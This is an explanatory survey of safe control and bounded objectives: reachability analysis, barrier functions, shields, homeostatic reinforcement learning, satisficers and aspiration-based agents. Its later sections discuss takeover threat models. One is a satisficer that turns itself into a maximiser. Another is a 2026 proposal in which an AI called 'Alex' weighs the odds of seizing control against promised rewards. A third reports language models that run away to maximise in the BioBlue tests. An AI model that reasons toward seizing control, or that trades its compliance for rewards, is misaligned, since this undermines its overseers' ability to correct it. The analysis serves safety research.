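Cheng's claim that prohibitions eventually leave only acceptable answers is informal, and the paper reports no new experiments. The set of answers can keep shrinking and still contain a disastrous answer that nobody thought to forbid. Marklund and colleagues made the same objection to patching an AI's objective one failure at a time. The set can also shrink until only useless answers remain, since a model that refuses every request breaks very few prohibitions.

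Many prohibitions also depend on context, as Cheng says preferences do. A home address is private when a stranger asks for it but not when the person who lives there does. Prohibitions can conflict too. If a model is forbidden to reveal a secret, mislead the user or refuse to answer, it has no permitted response to a direct question about the secret.

The argument is more convincing for harms with a clear test, such as a robot entering a pit or a program deleting a protected file. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to handle this way, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency and learning the rest from preferences.

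## Constraints that must hold in every state

A limit on expected total cost is poorly suited to harms that must never happen even once, because a policy can meet the limit and still cause rare disasters. Discounting makes this worse. With γ at 0.99, a crash with a cost of 1 at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the discounted total, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step still meets a limit of 0.2.

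Adding costs together also confuses how bad an event is with how often it happens. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 0.1 each time it passes too close to a person and 1 for hitting someone. Ten near misses then have the same total as one collision. The designer can instead judge a run by its worst moment,

max(c₀, c₁, c₂, …)

which is 0.1 for the near misses, however many there are, and 1 for the collision.

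If only collisions had a cost, a limit of zero on the sum of non-negative costs would also forbid every collision. But that sum would be zero for every run without a collision, whether the robot missed people by a metre or a centimetre. Researchers therefore often give each state a safety margin g(s), which is positive when the state is allowed and negative when it breaks a rule. For a car approaching a wall, the margin can be the gap between them. If the cost of each state is −g(s), the worst cost in a run is minus its smallest margin.

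### A car that cannot stop in time

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. Suppose a wall blocks the whole road 30 metres ahead. The car has touched nothing and broken no rule, but it is going to crash. Even with full braking from now on, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 10 m/s.

The safe set contains only the states from which the agent can avoid every forbidden state forever. For this car, those are the states where the gap is at least v²/10, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. A program that checks only whether the car is touching the wall warns too late for the car to stop. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions which seem to break no constraint can lead to states where catastrophe is unavoidable.

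The safe set depends on the road and on what the car can do. It is larger when there is room to steer round the obstacle and smaller on ice. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated the set for a real car on a slippery surface, using data from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers. As the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, the region from which the car could no longer avoid the obstacle extended further back along the road.

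### Calculating the safe set

Reachability analysis finds the safe set by working backwards from the forbidden states. Let V(s) be the smallest margin on the path from s when the agent acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible. If each action has only one possible outcome,

V(s) = min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

The value V of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best achievable future margin. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

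The ordinary Bellman equation adds the present reward to the future value, so a gain at one time can make up for a loss at another. This is unsuitable for a constraint that must hold in every state. If the car that starts 30 metres from the wall could pass through it, full braking would give gaps of 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10 metres at one-second intervals. These add up to 25, a positive total even though the car crashes. Their minimum is −10, which correctly marks the starting state as unsafe.

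Learning V from experience is harder because, as in a loop that costs nothing, a wrong estimate can support itself. A car parked 10 metres from the wall stays where it is, so its value has to satisfy V = min{10, V}. The right answer is 10, but any lower number also fits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, explain that the recursion is not a contraction, which means that applying it repeatedly need not bring different estimates closer together. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues solved this problem with a discount factor:

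V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

As with Feinberg's random time limit, the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, and if it ends, only the current margin counts. For the parked car, 10 is now the only solution. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this contraction lets standard learning methods, which adjust each estimate towards the one that follows it, converge on a single answer.

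Too much discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. The table shows the values for the braking car, with one step per second.

| Seconds from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap (m) | 30 | 12.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 |
| V without discounting | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| V with γ = 0.9 | −3.0 | −6.6 | −8.8 | −9.8 | −10 |
| V with γ = 0.8 | 3.1 | −3.6 | −7.6 | −9.5 | −10 |

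At γ = 0.8, the starting state has a positive value even though the crash is certain. The discounted value approaches the true value as γ approaches 1, so programs usually raise γ during training.

Another error arises because recursions of this kind, including the one from 2019, are exact only when outcomes are certain, as Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) note in *To the Max*. Suppose the present margin is 1 and the smallest future margin will be 5 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The average is 3.5, so the recursion gives min{1, 3.5} = 1, and the state looks safe despite a one-in-ten chance of disaster. One remedy is to replace the average with the worst outcome the designer considers possible, as Jiang and colleagues do for disturbances such as bumps in the road.

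An exact calculation is possible only for small systems. With 100 grid points per variable, the gap and speed need 10,000 points, but the six variables Jiang and colleagues use for their car would need a trillion, so they trained a neural network to estimate V.

### Barrier functions

Once designers know a safe set, they still have to keep the agent inside it. One method uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or more on a set of safe states and negative outside it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual condition for a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the control:

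∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the condition is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but allows no further fall once h reaches zero. At each moment, a program finds the control that meets the condition and is closest to the original controller's output. If the model is right and such a control always exists, a system that starts with h at zero or above stays there forever.

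For the car, h can be the gap minus v²/10. The condition then limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

With α at 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed when the gap is 60 metres, must brake at 2.5 m/s² when it is 50 metres, and must brake fully when it is 40 metres. A higher α lets the car start braking later.

The gap alone would not work as a barrier function, because braking changes the car's speed at once but its position only later. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the controls to affect the rate of change of a similar function.

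The program may also find no control that works. This can happen when safety conditions conflict with the limits of the motors or brakes, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Conditions can also conflict with each other. For example, the car may need to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the wall, while a lorry close behind makes braking above 1 m/s² unsafe. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues give tests that identify regions where a suitable control always exists.

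A wrong model can be just as dangerous. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², a car that starts to brake 40 metres from the wall hits it at about 12.6 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under certain conditions, a system with disturbances stays within a relaxed version of the original set. The designer therefore has to leave a buffer large enough for the disturbances.

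Even a filter with a perfect model can stop the agent from doing its job. If a controller always steers a robot straight towards a goal behind a pillar, the smallest safe change to its command may stop the robot in front of the pillar and keep it there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as cycles and unbounded paths.

### Planning ahead under constraints

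Model predictive control uses a model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The controller chooses the lowest-cost plan whose predicted states all meet the constraints, carries out its first action, and plans again from the new state.

These constraints cover only the planned steps. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and its controller plans one second ahead. A plan to hold that speed ends 30 metres from the wall without breaking a constraint, but from there a crash is certain. The designer can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the model is exact and the first plan meets the requirement, the controller can always fall back on the rest of its previous plan.

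When no plan meets every constraint, the controller must still act. Fischer and colleagues' motorway controller can violate a collision constraint but incurs a penalty for doing so, which guarantees that the calculation has an answer. Whether the constraint prevents a collision then depends on the size of the penalty. To run in real time, the controller also simplifies the problem around its previous plan, so it may miss a better but very different plan, such as overtaking on the other side. Fischer and colleagues use a learned policy to suggest alternatives, and report better safety and performance in a motorway scenario than with either the controller or the policy alone.

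A controller of this kind can also check commands from another system. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), any algorithm or human driver may propose a command, and the filter either passes it on or changes it. The tradeoff between safety and speed is clear in racing, because the fastest laps use almost all of the tyres' grip and even a small safety buffer slows the car.

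### Shields with a backup plan

A shield needs a backup policy that can bring the agent to safety, and a model that predicts where taking the proposed action and then following the backup would lead. If the predicted path is safe, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup at once. It doesn't need a barrier function or a search over every plan.

Suppose the car chooses an action every second, and its backup is full braking. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, the shield allows it to hold its speed for another second, because it will then have 40 metres to stop. At 58 metres, the shield brakes. Each permitted action leaves a working backup for the next step, so a car that starts with a working backup always has a safe action, as long as the model's predictions are right.

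The backup limits how permissive the shield can be. If the backup can only brake, the shield rejects actions that would be safe if the backup could also swerve. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods, including model predictive shielding, by the states in which each does not override the original controller.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists practical requirements for safety filters in general. A filter must act in time, and it needs up-to-date estimates of the state, feasible alternatives to an unsafe command, and a fallback if its calculation fails. At 20 m/s, a half-second-old reading of the car's position is off by 10 metres.

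### Learning safety and the task together

Filters that step in only at the edge of the safe set can make an agent's movements jerky, because the policy behind them keeps trying to leave. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a single policy to account for both safety and reward. Leaving out discounting and chance, the value of an action in their method is roughly

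Q(s, a) = min{r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), K × Q_safe(s, a)}

where Q_safe is the worst future margin under the agent's current policy, and K is a large positive number. If an action leads to a forbidden state, Q_safe is negative, so no reward can make the action's value positive. If the action is safe and K is large enough, the second term is larger than the first, and the agent simply maximises reward.

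K depends on how close the least cautious safe policy comes to danger. With γ at 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a smallest safety value of 0.1, the researchers' formula gives a K of 1,010. A smallest safety value of 0.01 would require a K ten times as large, and very large values of K can make training unstable.

For problems with finitely many states, Rao and colleagues prove that learning approaches the highest reward any safe policy can earn. The proof assumes that learning settles near estimates that already select safe actions, and that Q_safe is negative for every action that might leave the safe set. The second assumption matters because their equation averages over chance outcomes, which can hide a small probability of disaster.

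JointSAC, a neural-network version of the method, was tested on eleven simulated robot tasks in which an opponent tried to make the robot break a rule or fail at its task. Each method was trained five times, and each trained policy was tested in 300 runs. The table shows the average reward on three of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
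|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on every task, or three failures in a hundred runs. That rate is low for a simulated robot but would be far too high for a car. JointSAC also earned more reward than the safety filter on ten of the eleven tasks, so much of the filter's caution was unnecessary. But JointSAC's cost was above zero on four tasks, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that using neural networks gives up the strict guarantee.

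### Results on a walking robot and a car

A filter or shield can use a learned value only if that value reliably indicates danger. Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, would later fall or be hit by an obstacle. Their method, λ-Reachability, takes the worst signal over a random number of future steps (about 100 on average), whereas the discounted recursion from 2019 uses only one future step in each update. The table gives the share of states leading to failure that the networks classified as safe.

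| Test | One-step method | λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% |

Looking further ahead clearly helped, but on the real robot the network still missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions less reliable outside the simulator. They tested only the warnings and did not use them to control the robot, so the results do not show how many accidents a filter would have prevented.

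Jiang and colleagues used their learned value to train a driving policy. The cost was zero inside the estimated safe set and rose to at most 1 outside it, and the algorithm limited the expected total of this cost. The safe set took future states into account, but the method enforced it only on average.

In ten simulated runs on a slippery road, the car always avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane. When the researchers based the cost only on the present state, the car still avoided every collision but completed the manoeuvre in 70 percent of runs. Looking ahead seems to have helped the car recover after swerving, though ten runs are too few to measure the difference well.

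Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy in a real car at about 15 m/s, on a surface where braking alone would take about 38 metres to stop the car. Compared with a conventional planner and predictive controller, the learned policy cut the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and more than halved the peak rate of turning. They report only one such comparison, with a stationary obstacle, so it shows that the method can work on a real car but not how often it would fail.

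### When nobody can write down the forbidden states

In all of these systems, designers can define the forbidden states using quantities that sensors or a simulator measure, such as distance, speed or the height of a robot's body. Forbidden states are much harder to define for an agent that answers questions, writes software or runs a business. No instrument measures how far a reply is from misleading its reader. The relevant state also includes the reader's beliefs and intentions, which the agent cannot observe. Rao and colleagues make the same point about robots, noting that their method assumes well-defined margins and a fully visible state, which are often unavailable outside a controlled setting.

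Some rules for such agents do have measurable variables, and looking ahead is useful there too. An agent with a budget of 1,000 that signs a four-month contract at 300 a month has spent nothing but has committed to spending 1,200. A filter that checked only the current balance would allow the contract, just as a check for contact with the wall would allow the car to drive on. A reachability calculation would reject the contract, but it would not show whether the contract was fraudulent.

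A guarantee against every possible outcome may also leave an open-ended agent with no permitted actions. A car designer can assume a limit on how slippery the road will be. It is much harder to assume a limit on what people might do with an answer, since someone could misuse even a recipe or a train timetable. If the filter has to allow for every possible reaction, it will block almost every reply. It could consider only likely reactions, but its guarantee would then depend on a prediction of human behaviour.

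The agent may not have a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but a program that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. Refusing to answer is safe for many questions, but not when someone needs urgent medical advice.

### Formal specifications and learned safety critics

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that a guarantee is useful even if it covers only some harms. A designer doesn't need to define every kind of harm to prove that an agent will never delete certain files or exceed a budget. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies safety filters to assisted racing, takes a similar view of limited guarantees. It criticises methods that do not define the conditions under which they should be safe, and associates them with higher failure rates.

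This is a good argument for writing down the rules that designers can state, but it does not show that those rules are enough. As with Cheng's prohibitions, the agent can still take a harmful option that nobody thought of, and a proof that it obeys the rules cannot show that a rule is missing.

*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending safety filters to generative AI by using the system's learned representations instead of measured variables. In one hypothetical conversation, the filter predicts a microwave accident and changes the assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Nobody would have to write a rule about bowls, but the system would have to predict what the user was going to do and recognise the danger. The example illustrates what such a filter should do, but it doesn't show that one can do it reliably.

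Another reply is that an agent can learn which actions are dangerous from examples of failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the environment signals only whether the agent has failed. A network called the safety critic learns to estimate the probability that each action will lead to failure, and training deliberately pushes its estimates upwards. Before acting, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one with an estimated risk below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

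On simulated tasks, including walking and handling objects, this method reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each update, but it multiplies the new policy's expected extra risk by the same large factor that appears in CPO's guarantee. Unless that risk is tiny or the critic greatly overestimates danger, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative.

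The critic removes the need to describe failure in advance, but someone or something still has to recognise it when it happens. Like Saunders and colleagues, the researchers accept that an agent with no other information must first fail a few times. This is tolerable when a simulated robot falls over. For an irreversible disaster, the examples would have to come from simulations or smaller accidents, and the critic would have to generalise correctly to an event it had never seen.

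## Objectives that are satisfied at a target

A designer might prefer an agent that stops because it has reached its target to one that would keep going without a filter or shield. Control engineers have built machines that stop at a target for decades, and these machines are the best support for the claim that cost minimisers do the same.

### A regulator that comes to rest

A regulator holds a quantity at a fixed value, as a car's cruise control holds its speed. Let x be the error, meaning the distance from the target, and let u be the controller's correction at each step. In the simplest case the correction just adds to the error:

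x′ = x + u

The controller incurs an undiscounted cost of x² + u² at every step, forever. Engineers call it a linear-quadratic regulator, because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.

Doubling the error and every correction multiplies the total cost by four, so the lowest total cost from x must have the form px² for some number p. The Bellman equation is then

px² = minᵤ [x² + u² + p(x + u)²]

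The bracket is smallest when u + p(x + u) = 0, which gives u = −px/(1 + p). Substituting this gives p = 1 + p/(1 + p), which simplifies to p² − p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is p ≈ 1.618, so the controller removes p/(1 + p) ≈ 0.618 of the error at each step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Correction | −6.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The effort falls along with the error. The total cost is about 162, compared with 200 for removing the whole error at once.

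This behaviour depends on the designer knowing the dynamics as well as on the floor at zero. If each correction turns out to be four times as strong as expected, the same rule gives x′ = x − 4 × 0.618x ≈ −1.47x, and the error runs 10, −14.7, 21.7, −31.9. The controller diverges while following a rule that its designer derived by minimising a cost, although LeCun could fairly reply that it no longer minimises that cost.

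The target must also be reachable. A heater that can warm a room only to 18 degrees will run at full power indefinitely if its target is 20. The cost must also be convex, with only one lowest point. A thermostat that could tamper with its thermometer would have a second way to reach zero cost, whatever the room's temperature.

Finally, the u² term penalises effort. Without it, the controller would remove the whole error in one step, however much force that took. With a term of 100u², it removes only about 9.5 percent of the remaining error per step. One such penalty is enough here because the regulator, unlike the paperclip factory's AI, has only one kind of action.

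### Set points in animals

Animals regulate many quantities at once, including temperature, water and blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this kind of regulation with reward learning. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ\*, and the animal's "drive" D is its distance from all the set points together:

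D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H′)

where H is the animal's internal state before the action and H′ its state afterwards. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises, and the theory fits animal behaviour best when n > m > 1.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single quantity is the square of its distance from the set point. The table shows what meals of different sizes are worth to an animal with an energy level of 30 and a set point of 50, which give a drive of 400.

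| Size of meal | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy afterwards | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Drive afterwards | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Reward | 300 | 400 | 300 | 0 | −500 |

A meal of 40 leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below, so the meal has no net benefit, and a larger one does harm. An agent that received a fixed reward per unit of food would always choose the largest meal.

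The same formula makes the animal risk-averse below its set point. A guaranteed meal of 10 is worth 300, while a coin toss between a meal of 20 and no meal is worth only 200 on average. One need also reduces the value of meeting another. If the animal is also 30 short of water, the meal of 10 is worth only about 79, because thirst now makes up most of the drive.

Maximising these rewards amounts to minimising distance from the set points, provided that the animal discounts. Writing Dₜ for the drive at step t,

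Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The animal cannot change D₀, so it maximises total reward by minimising the discounted total of future drive. If γ is 1, only the first and last drives count, so an animal that nearly starves and then recovers scores as well as one that stays healthy. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount. The reward is very close to the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which would use Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. With that extra γ, the later drives would cancel completely from the total, and the animal would have no reason to act.

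In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit at a time. It never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps, although it started with no information about which states were dangerous. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The small steps explain much of this, because an agent that drifts outwards receives mild punishments long before it reaches a fatal state. An agent that could move 100 units in a single action would have no such warning.

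An agent with a set point may also act before a deviation occurs. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that regularly received a cue before an alcohol injection learned to warm themselves in advance. After eight days the drop in temperature had nearly disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The model reproduces this because preventing a later deviation is worth as much as correcting one. By the same logic, a robot that must keep its battery charged next year has a reason to secure a supply of electricity now.

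Regulation also depends on accurate measurement. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste before they digest it, and seek out calorie-free saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has since extended the approach to deep learning.

### Language models with bounded goals

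Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI systems should have several homeostatic goals, which reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour because exceeding each goal's range is harmful. He first built a set of grid worlds to test whether agents can stay within such ranges. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarises the eight main environments as covering mistakes such as consuming too much of something the agent needs in moderation, and neglecting one objective for another.

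In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) then removed the grid and gave similar tasks as text to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model received the rules and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps per task.

| Task | A good policy | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
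| Hold one level near a target | Replace what is lost | Largely succeeded |
| Hold two independent levels | Replace what is lost from each | Often drove one far past its target, or neglected one |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Leave enough to regrow | One took too little and fell into repetitive swings; the other took too much |
| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | Keep them equal | Often put everything into one |

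In the tasks with levels, random changes reduce each level by 1 per step on average. The model gains 1 for each unit it consumes, but when a level is more than 10 from its target, the model loses 10 for every unit of distance. Consuming 20 units when the level is on target therefore gains 20 and then loses about 190. The penalty for maximising a single quantity is even larger in the task with two totals. A model that divides its ten units per step well earns about 337 over the run, while one that puts them all into one total earns about 232 and loses more than 24,000 in penalties for imbalance.

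The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. Pihlakas and colleagues report that they rarely recovered, even though their context windows, which hold the text a model can take into account, were far from full. One model increased its consumption at every step. A hint about the need for balance improved results on the task with two totals but did not prevent every failure.

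These observations come from reading logs, which is a reasonable method because failures begin at different steps and may favour either objective, so averaging over runs hides them. But with ten runs per model, "often" is consistent with a wide range of true failure rates. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The design also rewards consumption without limit, unlike Keramati and Gutkin's formula, so a model that overlooks the penalties still has a reward to maximise.

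It is also unclear whether the models were maximising anything. A model that has consumed 4, 5, 6 and 7 units may consume 8 next because that continues the sequence, which would look like maximisation in a log. A later version of *BioBlue* favours an explanation of this kind, in which the model increasingly copies patterns from its recent actions instead of following its instructions. The paper does not settle why this happens only when there are several objectives.

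Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes an experiment that could help to show whether a model is copying its own earlier actions or has a real tendency to maximise. The model would see the current state but not its history. It should recover if it had only been copying, and keep maximising if the tendency is real. The follow-up would also score runs on a "Runaway Index" and test remedies, such as returning the model to an earlier point in the run when it goes wrong. The document is a plan and has no results.

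The experiments so far show that stating a bounded goal in a prompt does not ensure bounded behaviour. They provide less evidence about training a model on a bounded objective, because the model only read the rewards as text and was not trained on them.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

Another approach is to change how an agent chooses, so that it accepts an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for this kind of choice in the 1950s. A satisficing delivery robot might accept any plan with an expected total of at least ten deliveries a day.

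Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficing offers little safety. Suppose the robot can plan its own routes and expect 10.2 deliveries, or write a program that maximises deliveries and expect 14. Both plans meet the threshold. Unless other people punish it for being a maximiser, a maximiser can expect at least as high a total as an equally able satisficer, so it can meet the threshold whenever the satisficer could. If writing "maximise deliveries" takes less work than planning the routes, a satisficer that can modify itself may well choose to become a maximiser.

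The argument proves that building a maximiser is acceptable to the robot, but not that the robot will build one. A robot that considers ordinary routes first and stops at the first acceptable one will never write the program, but a robot that looks for the plan with the least work might. The threshold itself gives no protection, so whether the robot builds a maximiser depends on the order in which it considers its options.

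### Aiming at an expected value

The SatisfIA project designs agents that aim to make the expected total equal to a target, which it calls an aspiration. Exceeding the target is as much a failure as falling short of it. The project illustrates its method with an agent that shops for apples.

The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with a probability of two thirds and otherwise leaves it at home with nothing. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Each choice therefore has a range of expected totals that the agent can still achieve:

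- walking: 3 to 6 apples
- public transport: 2 to 4
- staying at home: 0

The agent computes these ranges in advance from two Bellman equations, one for the highest expected total and one for the lowest. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each action, find the value in its range that is closest to the target.
2. Pick one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
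3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the target.
4. In the state that follows, set a new target at the same relative position in the new range.

With a target of 1 apple, the agent might stay at home half the time and otherwise take public transport, aiming for 2. With a target of 3, it can take public transport every time. Since 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, the agent's new target on reaching the market is 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, so it chooses one pack or two with equal probability. Its expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

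The project proves that the method meets the target in expectation if the target lies within the initial range and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers finite tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

Many different policies can meet a target set as an expected value. The agent in the example can get an expected 3 apples by taking public transport, which yields 0, 3 or 6 apples with a probability of one third each, or by walking and buying one pack, which always yields exactly 3. At a larger scale this freedom can be dangerous. An agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature could meet its target by randomising between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's aim in step 2 is therefore to use the freedom to favour actions with less variable results or smaller effects on the world. This is the main advantage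 over maximising, which typically leaves only one policy or a few equivalent ones.

Aiming at an exact value weakens Armstrong's argument but does not defeat it. A program that makes 14 deliveries a day misses a target of 10, so the robot can no longer simply hand the job to it. But the robot could run the program on five randomly chosen days out of every seven and do nothing on the others, which averages 10 deliveries a day (14 × 5/7 = 10). Steps 1 to 3 allow this. Only a further rule in step 2, such as a preference for less variable results, would make the robot plan its own ten deliveries instead. The protection therefore comes mostly from the additional safety criteria, which are still under development.

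Critics raised related objections in the comments on Jobst Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, which describes his work on such agents. One pointed out that an agent with a bounded goal, such as making a billion paperclips, might still eliminate humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig replied that his designs include a target probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the agent does not end up maximising its chance of meeting the goal. In the earlier paperclip order, an agent that had to succeed with probability 0.999 could stop after counting and shipping the paperclips.

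Another commenter argued that any agent with consistent preferences maximises some utility function, so an agent that maximises nothing makes no sense. Heitzig replied that this is true but trivial. For any program, someone can define a function that equals 1 for the output the program would produce and 0 for any other. The program then "maximises" this function, although nobody used it to choose the program's behaviour.

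The two sides did not settle the objection that power is useful for most goals, whether or not the agent maximises. Heitzig accepted this, but had yet to see a formal argument that a non-maximiser would be as likely to seek power as a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly provides one, because it covers some other ways of making decisions. Heitzig regards giving up maximisation as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

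The SatisfIA project assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world. This is a practical obstacle because it rules out building the agent the way developers build today's language models, as a single large neural network that learns its own way of choosing.

### Giving an AI what it wants

A 2026 proposal concerns AI systems that already have preferences nobody intended. Some of these preferences may be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score for its work without caring what happens in the world. The author suggests that developers satisfy such preferences as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control, and as long as satisfying them does not make the AI much less useful or more ambitious.

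In one example, an AI called Alex wants a reward of 1 on each task and would not give up a guaranteed reward for any option with more than a 1 percent chance of getting 0. The developers give Alex a reward of 1 for every task on which they do not catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. If Alex does not care which version of it they deploy, they can compute a training update with the promised reward and never use the resulting model.

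Let c be the probability, in Alex's estimate, that the developers will keep their promise, and q its estimate of the chance that an attempt to take control would succeed. The attempt is attractive only if

q > 0.99c

If Alex is 95 percent sure of the developers, it needs about a 94 percent chance of success, but if it is only 50 percent sure, a chance just below 50 percent is enough. The protection therefore depends as much on the developers' credibility as on the size of the reward.

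To find out what an AI wants, developers would offer it a choice between a fixed payment and a gamble on getting its most preferred outcome, and raise the payment until the AI accepts it. In a simple version of this test, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one of two attempts and declined both options in the other. Two conversations cannot show whether the model has no easily satisfied preferences, cannot report them, or is unwilling to.

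The author describes several limits of this approach. An AI far more powerful than humanity would probably not remain content under human control unless its goals were mostly aligned with people's. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, and training it to try harder might make it harder to satisfy. The most serious problem arises if the AI also has an ambitious goal, which could determine its behaviour once its easily satisfied goals are met.

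The same effect appears in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, where giving the thirsty animal water raises the value of its next meal from 79 to 300. Satisfying one drive gives the remaining drives more influence, so it does not calm an agent overall. The author therefore thinks the idea is most promising for early systems whose main drive is to score well, and expects it to help them concentrate on work that people find hard to check.

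### The dark room

Reaching a target can also be too easy. According to active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, living things act so as to avoid surprise. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprise = −ln p(observation)

On a street where eight sights are equally likely each minute, every sight has a surprise of ln 8, or about 2.1. In a dark, silent room, where the next observation is always the same, surprise is zero. An agent that minimises surprise should apparently find such a room and stay there. Critics call this the dark-room problem. It resembles the case of the hospital robot that emptied its ward, except that this agent would leave the street rather than empty it.

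Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what kind of creature is in the room. An animal whose ancestors survived by eating and moving about is, in effect, built to expect to be fed and active, so it would find a long stay in the dark very surprising.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes the reply more precise. Keramati and Gutkin treat the drive as a measure of surprise, D(H) = −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the animal in internal state H. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also interprets both choosing and learning as ways of reducing surprise. If an animal's energy normally varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, being d units away from 50 adds d²/200 to its surprise. Once its energy has fallen from 50 to 30, hunger adds 2.0, almost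 as much as the sights of the street would add, and soon after that going out becomes the less surprising choice.

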